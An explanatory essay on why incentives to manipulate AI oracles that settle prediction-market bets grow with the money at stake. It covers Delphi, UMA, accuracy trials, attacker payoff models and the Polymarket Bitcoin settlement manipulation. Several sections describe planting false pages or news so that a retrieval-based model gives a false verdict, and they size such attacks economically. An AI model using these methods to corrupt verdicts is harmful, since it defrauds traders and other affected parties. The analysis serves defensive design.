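# Manipulation incentives that grow with the money riding on AI verdicts

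## AI verdicts that decide who gets paid

An AI verdict is an AI system's answer to a factual question on which a payment depends. The question can be as minor as "Did it rain in Los Angeles on April 8, 2026?" That example comes from *Create a Market*, part of the manual for Delphi, a betting platform from Gensyn, which builds computing networks for AI. On Delphi, the person who opens a bet chooses the language model that will settle it. In this example, the model is told to check a page on Weather Underground, a weather website, and answer Yes if the page shows any precipitation and No if it shows none. Traders holding shares in the right answer are paid, and the others lose their stake.

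That bet depends on one number on one web page. Nobody would bother to falsify the number with $50 at stake, but somebody might with $5 million, and the rain gauge, the website and the model would be no better protected with the larger sum.

### Prediction markets and oracles

A prediction market sells shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) explains how the price becomes a forecast. If a $1 share costs 30 cents, traders who think the event is more than 30% likely have a reason to buy, and those who think it is less likely have a reason to sell, so the price ends up near the traders' collective estimate of the event's probability.

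These markets are now large. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, puts trading volume on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Volume counts a share again each time it changes hands. Open interest, the money locked in unsettled bets, is smaller, but a single question can still attract large sums. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported more than $170 million in bets on a US–Iran ceasefire at Polymarket, a rival platform.

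Kalshi's staff look up what happened and settle each market. Polymarket and Delphi hold the money in smart contracts, which are programs that pay out automatically and run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in agreement). A smart contract can't look up the outcome on a website, because every computer on the network has to repeat its calculation and get the same result, and a website may return something different a minute later. The outcome has to come from a source outside the blockchain, called an oracle, which can be a data feed, a vote, a company or an AI.

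Oracles also matter outside betting. In decentralized finance, smart contracts lend and exchange cryptocurrency without a bank, and a lending contract needs data on what a borrower's collateral is worth. If it receives an inflated price, it will lend too much. Kota cites losses of over $400 million from 41 such attacks in 2022. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, argues that AI can't remove the difficulty. A blockchain can guarantee that nobody altered a fact after it arrived, but not that the fact was true on arrival, and an AI oracle depends on its inputs like any other.

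### From the rain gauge to the payout

Six things happen between the weather and the money, and someone can interfere with each of them.

1. Rain falls or doesn't, and a gauge records it. Anyone who can reach the gauge can change the reading.
2. The reading travels to Weather Underground, which publishes a figure for the day. Someone with access to the site, or to the data flowing into it, can change the figure.
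3. The model looks for evidence. This step is retrieval: the system searches for and reads outside pages before answering, instead of relying on what it learned in training. The rain prompt names its page. A looser prompt leaves the model to search, and then anyone who can push a page up the search results affects what the model reads.
4. The model reads what it found. If someone published a page to mislead it (a planted page), the falsehood gets in here.
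5. The model answers. The market's creator chose the model and wrote the prompt, and either choice can tilt the result. Gensyn's experience on its test network, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, was that a vague prompt is the cheapest route to a wrong settlement.
6. The creator selects the outcome that the model's response indicates, as Gensyn's *Settling a Market* instructs, and the winners claim their money. A careless or dishonest creator can do damage at this last step too.

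The second step can go wrong without any attacker. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, gives an example in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Traders had bet on the date a US government shutdown would end, and the rules based the outcome on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on November 12, but the website didn't change until November 13, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. Attackers exploit the same gap between an event and the page that reports it, as someone allegedly did by editing an online map of the war in Ukraine to win a bet on territory.

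There is experimental evidence for the fourth step. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), researchers fed invented news to their own copies of public forecasting systems, which read the news and estimate the chance of an event. The false stories moved the estimates by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a handful of articles flipped most forecasts. Forecasts are probably easier to manipulate than verdicts that settle bets, though, because there is no firm record of a future event to contradict an invented story, as there is for last Tuesday's rain. Such records offer the least protection on obscure questions, where there may be only two or three pages of honest information.

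Delphi offers two ways to carry out steps three to six, and different people could be tempted to manipulate the verdict in each. One uses cloud models such as GPT or Claude, which fetch the page themselves. Nobody can rerun such a model and be sure of getting the same result, so traders have to trust the cloud provider and the creator. The other uses a smaller model with no internet access. The creator copies the data from the named website into the prompt, runs the model, and publishes a receipt that lets anyone repeat the computation and confirm the output.

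A valid receipt doesn't guarantee that the model was given correct data. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* acknowledges this with the example of a market on whether oil will pass $120. If the market's creator enters the true price of $107, the model answers No and the receipt checks out. The receipt would also check out if the creator entered a false price, because the model would work from that price instead. The creator can gain or lose by the number they enter, because the cash that starts trading leaves them holding shares. Traders have a partial remedy, since the market's page lists its sources and they can look up the figure themselves.

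### A model fixed before the betting opens

Hall's proposal is a response to the people who settle bets now. Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody objects within a set period. If somebody objects, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens the voter holds. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that some of these voters held bets in the markets they were ruling on.

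Hall would give the ruling to a language model. Whoever creates the contract commits the exact model version and prompt to the blockchain before trading opens. Traders can then inspect the model, the prompt and the sources the model can use, and stay out if they dislike the arrangement. After the event, the committed model runs with the committed prompt, and its output decides who collects.

Hall's case for this is mostly about corruption. People can bribe committee members and edit public maps or Wikipedia pages. A model with fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) has no money on the outcome and can't be bribed. To change its answer, an attacker would have to corrupt the sources it reads or poison its training data long before the contract exists. Hall considers both "costly and uncertain" compared with bribing an oracle or editing a map. He accepts that models make mistakes,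 but argues that traders can allow for them in the price as long as they are predictable.

Hall also concedes the main weakness. If the prompt relies on particular news outlets, adversaries can try to plant stories in them, which is expensive at a major outlet but perhaps feasible at a small one. He calls this "the map-editing problem in a different form" and recommends using several diverse sources. This weakness undercuts much of the comparison with maps. Fixing the model in advance secures the fifth step of the path but does nothing to protect the first four, and when the model's main source is an editable map, corrupting the verdict costs about as much as editing the map. Predictability also helps attackers, because someone who knows the model and the prompt in advance can test privately which false evidence would change the answer before paying to plant it.

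Gensyn, whose investors include a16z crypto, the firm that published Hall's article, has put a related argument into algebra in Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*. A model answers first, and token holders can overturn the answer if a share α of the vote goes against it. Let ε be the model's error rate. When the model is right, an attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn it. When the model is wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes 1 − α. Gensyn measures the weakness of the whole arrangement by multiplying the chance of each situation by how easy it makes the attack, and taking the larger result:

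max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

The two terms are equal when α = 1 − ε, where each is ε(1 − ε). For a model that errs 5% of the time, that means a threshold of a 95% vote to overturn and a score of 0.0475. If bettors can shape the first answer, as they can under UMA, no threshold does better than 0.5.

That large improvement depends on ε staying at 5% when people have money on the answer. If an attacker plants a page that makes the model answer falsely, honest voters need 95% of the votes to correct it, so the attacker can block them with a little over 5%. Gensyn lists robust data sources among the properties a good oracle needs but leaves the full treatment for later.

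### The AI oracles in use and on trial

Delphi is the clearest case of an AI oracle in live use. It launched on April 22, 2026, when only invited users could create markets, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Delphi has since moved to Gensyn's main network.

The largest platforms have been more cautious. UMA built an AI agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which searches for evidence, drafts an answer and passes it to a second component for checking. UMA (2025) said in July that the bot was shadowing human proposers and posting its recommendations on X, with no real assets depending on them. Polymarket's newer contracts still connect to a version of UMA's oracle that keeps the proposal and dispute cycle, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit*. Kalshi has an AI agent called Harrison, but its job is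 to find ambiguous wording before a market opens, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*.

Chainlink, the dominant supplier of blockchain oracles, and UMA have both published accuracy figures. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) tested a system for Chainlink on Polymarket questions that had each seen over $100,000 of trading. UMA published its results in *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025). Academics have run similar tests. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, used only disputed markets, while Kota used questions from Kalshi.

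| Trial | Questions | Match with the official outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1,660 Polymarket outcomes | 89.30% (sports 99.7%, cryptocurrency 85.0%, politics 84.3%) |
| UMA, first attempt | Polymarket questions | about 60% |
| UMA, Optimistic Truth Bot | Polymarket questions | about 78%; about 95% without early or ambiguous cases |
| Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 | 259 disputed Polymarket markets | 89.58% |
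| Kota, DeepSeek V3 | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 82.42% |

An accuracy of 89% is less impressive than it sounds for this purpose, since it means roughly 178 wrong outcomes in Chainlink's trial. UMA's 95% excludes the cases most likely to cause a dispute. Human proposers also set a fairly high standard. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported that when UMA restricted who may propose outcomes on Polymarket, the first approved group included users with more than 20 proposals and over 95% accuracy. Wen and colleagues measured agreement with UMA's votes, some of which traders bitterly contest, so a mismatch isn't always the model's error.

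The trials used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher. Kota also found that a panel of three models gained only about one percentage point over the best single one. A bigger limitation is that all these tests measured error rates when nobody was trying to manipulate the models. Nobody had money riding on the test models' answers, so nobody had a reason to plant anything on the web for them to read.

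### When an attack pays

Betting is the most direct case of money depending on an AI's answer, but there are others. Chainlink's researchers describe insurance that pays automatically once an AI confirms a storm or a delayed flight. When a shopper asks an AI model for the best mattress, the company it recommends gets the sale. Gensyn points to résumé screening and appeals against content moderation, where someone likewise gains from a particular answer and may be able to influence what the AI reads.

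In all of these cases, an attack pays when the expected winnings exceed the cost of corruption. The expected winnings are the prize, which is the payout an attacker collects if the false verdict stands, multiplied by the chance that it stands. The cost of corruption is the least the attacker must spend or lose to make the false verdict stand. UMA's design relies on the same comparison, since buying enough tokens to control a vote is supposed to cost more than anyone could win by doing so.

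The potential gain from manipulating an AI verdict rises with the money staked on it. The cost of corrupting a source often doesn't, because editing a page or publishing a false article takes the same work regardless of the stakes. For example, using invented figures, if a planted article costs $2,000 and succeeds one time in five, it brings in an average of $200 when the prize is $1,000, which is far less than it costs. With a prize of $1 million, the same article on the same website, aimed at the same model, brings in an average of $200,000.

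Hall advises platforms to try AI judges on lower-stakes contracts first and build a track record. This is a sound way to learn how often a model makes mistakes when no one is trying to manipulate it. But people have little reason to manipulate verdicts on small bets, so a clean record on them is a poor guide to how the model will perform when more money is at stake.

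## Adding up what an attacker could win

Platforms and newspapers usually measure prediction markets by trading volume, which greatly overstates what anyone could win by corrupting a verdict. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) put the combined volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at about $24 billion in April 2026, up from less than $5 billion the previous September. Pew counted each share at the $1 it would pay if it won, so a share that sold for 40 cents added $1 to the total, and each resale added another $1.

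Some volume figures have also been wrong. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, showed that many dashboards counted each Polymarket trade twice, once from each side. Slivkoff works for Paradigm, an investor in Kalshi, but several of the dashboards' makers agreed with him and began correcting their figures. In one of his examples, a trader sold 10,000 Yes shares for $90. A second trader bought about 3,157 of them. The exchange paired the other 6,843 with No shares that a third trader was selling and redeemed each pair for $1, which a Yes share and a No share are always worth together. The dashboards' method added about $6,900 to volume, while the money staked on the market fell by about $6,843.

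Open interest is a better guide than volume to what an attacker could win. On Kalshi, 10,000 outstanding contracts mean $10,000 at stake, according to *open interest daily*, the data company Allium's guide to its figures. On Polymarket US, Polymarket's regulated American exchange, trading volume was about $14.77 billion in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). Open interest there was about $360 million on November 27, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket U.S. Market Open Interest Stands Near $360 Million* (2026). The month's volume was roughly 40 times the money at stake. Even the $360 million covers every market on the exchange, whereas a false verdict usually settles only one.

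### The position one attacker could build

A market with $1 million of open interest contains a million Yes shares and a million No shares. A false Yes verdict would pay the whole $1 million to the holders of Yes shares, but an attacker would collect only on the shares they owned.

However, an attacker can raise the potential winnings above today's open interest by placing new bets, as long as somebody takes the other side. When one person buys a Yes share for 5 cents and another buys a No share for 95 cents, the exchange creates a new pair of shares and open interest rises by $1. Plenty of people may want to buy the No shares, because once it's clear that the event didn't happen, paying 95 cents for one looks like an easy way to make 5 cents.

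The order book, which lists the prices at which other traders are offering to buy or sell, limits how much an attacker could win. Only so many shares are on offer at the lowest price, and the rest of a bigger order fills at higher prices. The table uses invented figures, with 80,000 Yes shares on offer at 3 cents, another 80,000 at 4 cents, and so on.

| Losing shares bought | Total cost | Average price | Payout if the false verdict stands |
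|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | $2,400 | 3 cents | $80,000 |
| 400,000 | $20,000 | 5 cents | $400,000 |
| 800,000 | $60,000 | 7.5 cents | $800,000 |

An attacker who spends $20,000 on 400,000 shares stands to collect $400,000 if the attempt succeeds and loses the $20,000 if it fails. Before any other costs, the attempt breaks even with a one in 20 chance of success. If planting false evidence costs another $30,000, the break-even chance rises to one in eight.

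In a thin order book, each further block of shares costs more, but the effect is gradual, because even 12 cents is a low price for a share that may pay $1. An attacker who expects to succeed one time in ten gains, on average, from every share bought below 10 cents, while one who expects to succeed half the time can keep buying up to 50 cents. A more reliable attack therefore justifies a bigger position and is also more likely to pay off.

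Real order books look somewhat like the invented one. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 Polymarket markets. In the median market, the best price accounted for about 14% of the shares available at the ten best prices, so a large order soon moves past the displayed price. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of automated trading strategies, gives the same warning about displayed prices, especially in thin markets. Long shots are also relatively expensive to trade. For shares under 10 cents, Dubach found a median gap between the best buying and selling prices of 18% of the share's price, equivalent to a bid of 5 cents and an offer of 6 cents. For shares near 50 cents, the gap was 4%.

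Dubach also found, less reassuringly, that markets priced near 0 or $1 had more shares on offer than markets of the same type, age and volume priced in the middle. The estimate implies that a market at 5 cents is roughly five times as deep as a similar one at 50 cents. An attacker buying a losing outcome buys at low prices, where more shares are available.

Many markets are too small to yield a large prize. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 US congressional races and reported that 87% held under $10,000. Nobody could collect $400,000 from one of those unless other traders put in far more money. Where there is more money, a few traders can account for much of it. The same group's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) controlled 68% of the midterm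 betting on Polymarket.

### Side bets that nobody can count

Even a perfect count of the money on one platform leaves out bets made elsewhere on the same verdict. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018), the white paper for an early blockchain prediction market, describes this problem. On Augur, holders of a token called REP report outcomes. If a dispute grows large enough, the platform splits into versions, one for each possible outcome, and holders move their REP to the version they support. The version that attracts the most REP wins, and Augur's unsettled markets move there. An attacker who won such a split with a false outcome, and held most of the REP in the winning version, could settle all those markets falsely too.

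The white paper divides the money at risk into two parts:

- Iₐ is the native open interest, meaning all the money held in Augur's unsettled markets.
- Iₚ is the parasitic open interest, meaning all the money in outside markets that follow Augur's results without paying its reporters a fee.

An attacker could gain at most Iₐ + Iₚ. This limit is conservative because reaching it would require owning every share of the falsely declared outcomes, far more than one person could normally buy.

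Augur can measure Iₐ exactly, but nobody can measure Iₚ, because anyone can open a market that copies Augur's results, even offline, and put any amount of money in it. Peterson and colleagues conclude that one can "never be objectively certain" that the oracle is secure against attackers who act for profit. An oracle can still be secure without its designer being able to prove it. If corrupting it costs $50 million and all the bets that depend on it, including those in outside markets, total $1 million, an attack would lose money.

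The white paper assumes that side bets never exceed half the native open interest. It also assumes that at least 20% of all REP moves to the true version in a split, and that REP in a false version becomes worthless. An attacker then has to sacrifice REP worth 20% of the token's total market value. That loss has to exceed 1.5 × Iₐ, so the total value of REP must be at least 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 times the money in Augur's markets. This multiple depends heavily on the guess about side bets. If side bets were twice the native open interest, it would be 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15.

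Side bets also make an attack cheaper. Outside markets have no reporters to pay, so they can undercut Augur's fees and draw business away from it. Lower fee income reduces the value of REP, which an attacker has to sacrifice. Augur's fees can also lag behind open interest, which can jump before a popular sporting event, because Augur raises them only once a week and by no more than a third. EconoTimes reported a jump of about 53% in open interest on Polymarket US in the week to November 27.

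### The economic soundness condition

Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, put the comparison between gain and cost into a general form. Their simplest oracle sends each question to a pool of token holders, who vote with their tokens and share a fee from whoever asked. Tokens whose owners lied or abstained then leave the pool for good and earn no more fees. The oracle is economically sound when

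I < ½ (p − p′) |T|

- I is the total benefit that all the voters together would get from a false answer. It includes side bets and derivatives in any currency.
- |T| is the number of tokens in the pool.
- p is the price, after the vote, of a token that remains in the pool.
- p′ is the price of a token that has left the pool because its owner lied.
- The ½ reflects the fact that a false answer can't win unless the owners of at least half the tokens lie or abstain.

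The right-hand side is the least that a false answer would cost the voters. With ten million tokens, each worth $4 in the pool and $1 after leaving it, that minimum is ½ × $3 × 10 million = $15 million. A false answer worth $12 million to the voters would lose them money, but another $5 million from side bets would make it profitable.

Whether the tokens are worth enough depends partly on fees. Suppose a betting platform asks n questions a year, each with the same amount I staked on it, and charges a fraction x of the stakes. It collects nxI a year in fees. If investors want an annual return of Y from holding the tokens, the pool is worth nxI/Y. Assuming that tokens outside the pool are worthless, the condition becomes x > 2Y/n. With one question a month and a required return of 30%, the fee would have to exceed 5%. Side bettors pay no fee, so if side bets matched the money on the platform,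 the minimum fee would double to 10%.

Williams and Peterson argue that every incentive-compatible oracle must meet an equivalent condition, even one run by a single company. An oracle is incentive compatible if honesty is the most profitable choice for the people who supply its answers, so a false answer must cost them more than they could steal with it. For a company, that cost might be lost customers and legal penalties instead of a drop in the value of its tokens. An oracle can fail the condition even if all its past answers were true.

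The same reasoning applies to AI verdicts, except that a model has no tokens to lose, so the right-hand side becomes the cost of corrupting its sources or the people who operate it. In a token system, that side can rise as betting grows, because more bets bring in more fees, which support the token's price, but a web page gets no harder to edit. Deposits from voters or operators can raise the cost, but side bets still go uncounted. Williams and Peterson call this the "parasite problem" and conjecture that no public oracle can solve it, because nobody can stop third parties from writing contracts on a published answer.

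### Prizes that share one source

Contracts can also depend on the same source without copying each other's verdicts. The rain bet in Delphi's manual relies on Weather Underground, as did a bet on San Francisco's daily high temperature in the Augur white paper eight years earlier. Suppose four platforms each had a $50,000 market on the same airport's temperature. Each platform might consider its own market too small to attract an attack, but one false reading could decide all four and put up to $200,000 within reach. The attacker could also buy the cheapest shares in four order books instead of buying increasingly expensive ones in a single book.

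Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts that pay according to whether Bitcoin rose over five minutes, fifteen minutes or four hours, all settled from one Chainlink price feed. Each fifteen-minute contract spans three five-minute ones and closes on the same price as the last of them, so someone who moved the price at that moment could win both. The winnings don't always add up fully, because each contract compares the closing price with its own starting price, and a small push changes the result only when those two prices are close. Dai and colleagues found strong signs of manipulation in the five-minute contracts and very little in the fifteen-minute ones.

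Parlays, which pay only if several predictions all come true, tie still more money to individual results. By Gouker's figures, they made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's third-quarter volume, or nearly half. A false result for one football game would affect the market on that game and every parlay that included it. A designer who looked only at that market's open interest would underestimate how much an attacker could win.

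Some of the largest gains may involve no bets. If a dishonestly obtained AI recommendation brought a mattress company 5,000 extra sales at a profit of $200 each, it would be worth $1 million, and no order book would limit the amount. If an arbitrator relied on an AI to establish when a storm struck, a company facing a $20 million claim could gain far more from a false date than anyone betting on the weather. A government accused of breaking a ceasefire might value a ruling in its favor more than any trader would. All of these gains belong in I, which covers every benefit from a false answer. None of them appears in a prediction market's accounts, but a limit on the stake still has to allow for them.

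### Whether visible positions deter attackers

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain. Its defenders could reply that other traders would notice someone buying 400,000 shares in an outcome that everyone knows to be false, and that the buyer would risk an investigation.

The Bitcoin contracts are a good test of this reply. All the Polymarket bets on them were public. After Polymarket launched the five-minute version in February 2026, large orders began arriving on Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in the last ten seconds before each contract closed. Prices then partly reversed within seconds, which suggests that the orders were meant to move the price and did not reflect real news. Dai and colleagues looked at the roughly 1,600 contracts with the most unusual late trading. In those, 821 wallets out of about 243,000 made $8.2 million over two months, while the same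 wallets broke even in the remaining contracts. Retail traders lost $7.6 million.

The researchers identified the 821 wallets by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent, so luck probably explains some of the total. But the unusual orders on Binance don't depend on how the researchers chose the wallets, and they largely disappeared in August, when Polymarket began settling on an average price instead of a single reading.

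Public records helped outsiders find the problem, which probably helped bring about that change. The researchers posted their paper on June 30, Bloomberg reported on it on July 15, and Polymarket announced the new rule on July 30. By then the contracts had been trading for more than five months, and the public records had not prevented the losses.

Insider trading offers weaker evidence in the same direction. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) draws on a list of eight publicly documented episodes, involving 32 Polymarket markets with about $4.21 billion in total volume. The public ledger evidently didn't stop those traders, but it may have stopped others, who wouldn't appear on such a list.

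Deterrence is likely to be weak. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) notes that Polymarket's traders appear under wallet addresses instead of names, and an attacker can divide a position among many wallets. The attacker's bets also look much like anyone else's. In Dai and colleagues' theoretical model, market makers see every order and still can't tell a manipulator from an ordinary bettor. The 400,000 shares in the earlier example cost only $20,000, so a platform that ranks positions by money spent could easily overlook them. Ranking positions by what they would pay if the outcome changed would work better, but it would miss bets placed elsewhere, as well as attackers with no position at all, such as a mattress company seeking a better recommendation.

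## Estimating how attack spending grows with the prize

A source that withstands a $10,000 attack may not withstand a $100,000 one, so a designer who knows the prize also needs to estimate how much an attacker would spend to win it. That amount depends on whether extra money improves the chance of success and whether anyone is spending to defend the true answer. In the calculations below, V is the prize and attackers care only about their average profit.

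### An attack with a fixed price

Suppose that spending F dollars always makes a false verdict stand and spending less always fails. A successful attack on a prize of V dollars earns a profit of V − F, so the attacker spends nothing when V is below F and exactly F when V is above it. If F is $10,000, the attacker spends nothing when the prize is $9,000 and $10,000 when it is either $11,000 or $11 million.

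Bribing the one employee who types a figure into a website has a roughly fixed price, F, although the employee may ask for more on learning what the figure is worth. The market creator on Delphi who could enter a false oil price is an extreme case, because F is close to zero. When the price is fixed, a platform can't count on rising attack spending as a warning, because attackers spend nothing until the prize passes F and then spend F however large the prize gets.

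### When more money buys better odds

Many attacks can fail, and spending more makes failure less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. This may well be true of planting false pages. In a simple model, an attacker who spends x succeeds with probability x/(x + c), where c is the amount that gives an even chance. If c is $10,000, the chance of success is 50% for an attacker who spends $10,000, 75% for $30,000 and 90% for $90,000.

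The attacker's average profit is

V · x/(x + c) − x

It's worth spending more until the last dollar brings back only a dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives cV/(x + c)² = 1, and therefore

x = √(cV) − c

The first dollar spent on an attack returns an average of V/c dollars, so nobody attacks when the prize V is below c. With c at $10,000, a prize of $40,000 draws $10,000 of spending and a prize of $1 million draws $90,000. Spending grows more slowly than the prize, falling from 25% of it to 9%, but the attack's chance of success still rises from 50% to 90%.

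Better protection can increase spending on attacks. If the prize stays at $1 million and c rises from $10,000 to $250,000, the attacker's optimal spending rises from $90,000 to $250,000, while the chance of success falls to 50%. When c reaches $1 million, the attacks stop. Low spending on attacks can therefore mean that a source is well protected or that it is very cheap to corrupt.

The formula is a convenient assumption. If a false claim has no effect until it reaches the few pages a model reads, the first several thousand dollars may buy nothing, and the attack will be more like one with a fixed price.

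### Contests between rivals

So far c has been constant, but people defending the true answer may spend more when they have more to lose. Economists often model such struggles as a Tullock contest, in which each rival's chance of winning equals their share of all the money spent.

Let n rivals each stand to gain V, and let X be their total spending. A rival who spends xᵢ has an average profit of V · xᵢ/X − xᵢ, and the best choice satisfies V(X − xᵢ)/X² = 1. If the rivals are equal, each spends X/n, and the condition becomes

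X = V(n − 1)/n

Two rivals together spend half the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. Doubling the prize doubles the spending.

| Prize | Fixed price of $10,000 | Better odds with more money, c = $10,000 | Two equal rivals, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $160,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| $1 million | $10,000 | $90,000 | $500,000 |

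The contest fits companies competing to be the product that an AI recommends, or large traders on opposite sides of a disputed verdict who each buy votes or collect favorable evidence. It is closely related to the square-root formula, because an attacker who spends x against one defender who always spends c has exactly an x/(x + c) chance of winning. Attack spending grows with the square root of the prize if the defender's spending stays fixed, and in proportion to the prize if the defender's spending grows at the same rate as the attacker's.

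On most bets, defenders will probably spend less than the attacker. Honest traders with $50 each at stake will tend to leave the defense to others. If the attacker would gain V and the defender only W, total spending in the contest is VW/(V + W). If V is $1 million and W is $10,000, total spending is about $9,900, nearly all of it by the attacker, who wins 99% of the time.

### Data that would tell the patterns apart

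A researcher would need to know what attackers spent on prizes of very different sizes while the source and its protection stayed the same. When the prize quadruples, spending on a fixed-price attack doesn't change and spending in a contest quadruples. Under the square-root formula, spending roughly doubles, but only when the prize is far above c. It triples between $40,000 and $160,000 in the table, so a researcher with data from a narrow range of prizes could easily mistake this pattern for a contest.

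Attack spending is hard to estimate from real attacks because failed attempts often go unnoticed and attackers don't publish their budgets. Big markets also tend to concern well-documented events, so c probably rises with V. A platform's total attack spending can also mislead, because it will grow as more markets become worth attacking, even if every attack costs $10,000. The best evidence would come from a sudden change in the money riding on a source that otherwise stayed the same.

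### The five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Polymarket made such a change when it launched its five-minute Bitcoin contracts. No AI was involved, but the contracts left an unusually detailed record of people manipulating a source to win bets.

Dai and colleagues matched more than 60 million trades in the five-minute contract with Binance's records of Bitcoin trades and orders. They divided each five-minute period into ten-second slices and compared the last slice with the first 25, for 100 days before Polymarket offered any of these contracts and for 56 days after the five-minute launch. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last slice was 50% higher relative to the rest of the period, and price moves were 15% larger. About a tenth of the last slice's price move reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with no reversal before the launch.

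The researchers also compared contracts with one another after the launch, because something else might have changed in the same months. In about 6% of them, a share cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small push could decide the result. The late surge in orders was about 3.9 times as large in those contracts as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. This comparison is more convincing than the first, because an unrelated change in Bitcoin trading wouldn't have been concentrated in the undecided contracts.

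The pushes often seem to have worked. The researchers labeled as manipulated the 10% of contracts with the most unusual late trading. Where traders had priced one side at 90 cents or more and the late orders went against it, the underdog won 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal contracts. Some of that gap would exist without any manipulation, since a large late order moves the price whatever the reason.

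Net Bitcoin orders in the last ten seconds averaged $1.7 million in the manipulated contracts, while the median contract traded only about 105,000 shares, each worth $1 at most. The manipulator could reverse the Bitcoin trade afterwards, so moving the price cost only the fees plus any loss when the price moved back. If those came to 0.1%, an invented figure, moving the price would have cost $1,700. The suspected manipulators made an average of about $5,100 on Polymarket per manipulated contract, before fees and any losses on Binance.

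Dai and colleagues did not test whether larger stakes drew larger pushes. Some of their other results bear on the question:

- When a five-minute contract and the fifteen-minute one closing with it were both undecided, the late surge was about 48 times as large as at an ordinary close with nothing left to decide. When only the five-minute contract was undecided, it was about five times as large. A bigger prize apparently drew a bigger push, but there were only 11 cases with both undecided.
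- Before the five-minute launch, the fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of these bets, and yet its effect on late orders was only about 7%. A large stake was not enough to attract much manipulation.
- Of the manipulated contracts, 56% fell in the American night and Asian day, compared with 40% of normal ones, and weekends were also overrepresented. Bitcoin trading is thinner then, so a push moves the price further. The measure itself exaggerates this pattern, because it divides the late orders by the usual flow earlier in the same five minutes.

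The launch shows that a new prize can lead to attacks on a source, and the other comparisons suggest that attackers cared a great deal about how much it cost to change the result. This evidence is not enough to tell whether attack spending grows linearly with the prize or with its square root.

The August rule change is better evidence about cost. Polymarket began settling contracts on a 60-second average price, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The researchers followed 921 wallets that had profited from manipulated contracts in the 79 days before the change. Their average gain per manipulated contract fell from $3,168 to $6, and the extra surge in undecided contracts disappeared. There was little sign that anyone had switched to pushing for the whole minute. This is consistent with manipulators stopping once the cost of an attack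 passes some threshold. In a Tullock contest, rival manipulators would have kept spending the same share of the prize on weaker pushes. Betting per contract also fell by more than a third, which may have contributed to the decline in manipulation.

The researchers' theoretical model supports a different remedy, a longer betting period. In the model, a manipulator can move the price only by a limited amount, and so can change the result only if earlier buy and sell orders have roughly canceled out. That becomes less likely as more orders arrive. If 30% of orders come from people who know the asset's true value, the chance that buy and sell orders exactly cancel out is about 46% after two orders and 7% after 20. The manipulator's average profit shrinks by the same factor. The weak effect in the fifteen-minute contracts is consistent with this.

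### Large positions and financial benchmarks

Banks and traders manipulated published numbers long before prediction markets grew. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark averaged from the reports of large banks, determined payments on contracts worth an estimated $200 trillion. In *Robust Benchmark Design* (2014), Duffie and Dworczak modeled how to calculate such a benchmark when the people supplying the data have money riding on it.

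In one model, a benchmark is a weighted average of the prices in actual trades. A trader can raise it by overpaying, which loses money on that purchase but gains money on any contracts that pay more when the benchmark rises. Suppose the benchmark is the plain average of 100 trades of $10 million each. Overpaying by 1% on one trade costs $100,000 and raises the benchmark by 0.01%. The trader profits if their other contracts are worth more than $1 billion, because 0.01% of $1 billion is $100,000.

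In this example, the threshold equals the total value of the trades behind the benchmark. A trader's motive to manipulate therefore grows with their position and is strongest when a thin market determines payments in a much larger one. The interbank loans behind LIBOR, for example, were tiny compared with the contracts that depended on it.

Duffie and Dworczak found that the best weighting gives almost no weight to small trades, because they cost little to fake. The weight rises with the size of the trade and then levels off, so that someone with an enormous position can't keep buying more influence. A manipulator then has little reason to trade beyond the size where the weight levels off, so spending would look much like the fixed-price pattern. They also found that the most accurate benchmark usually allows some manipulation, because a rule that removed every incentive to cheat would often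 discard too much useful data.

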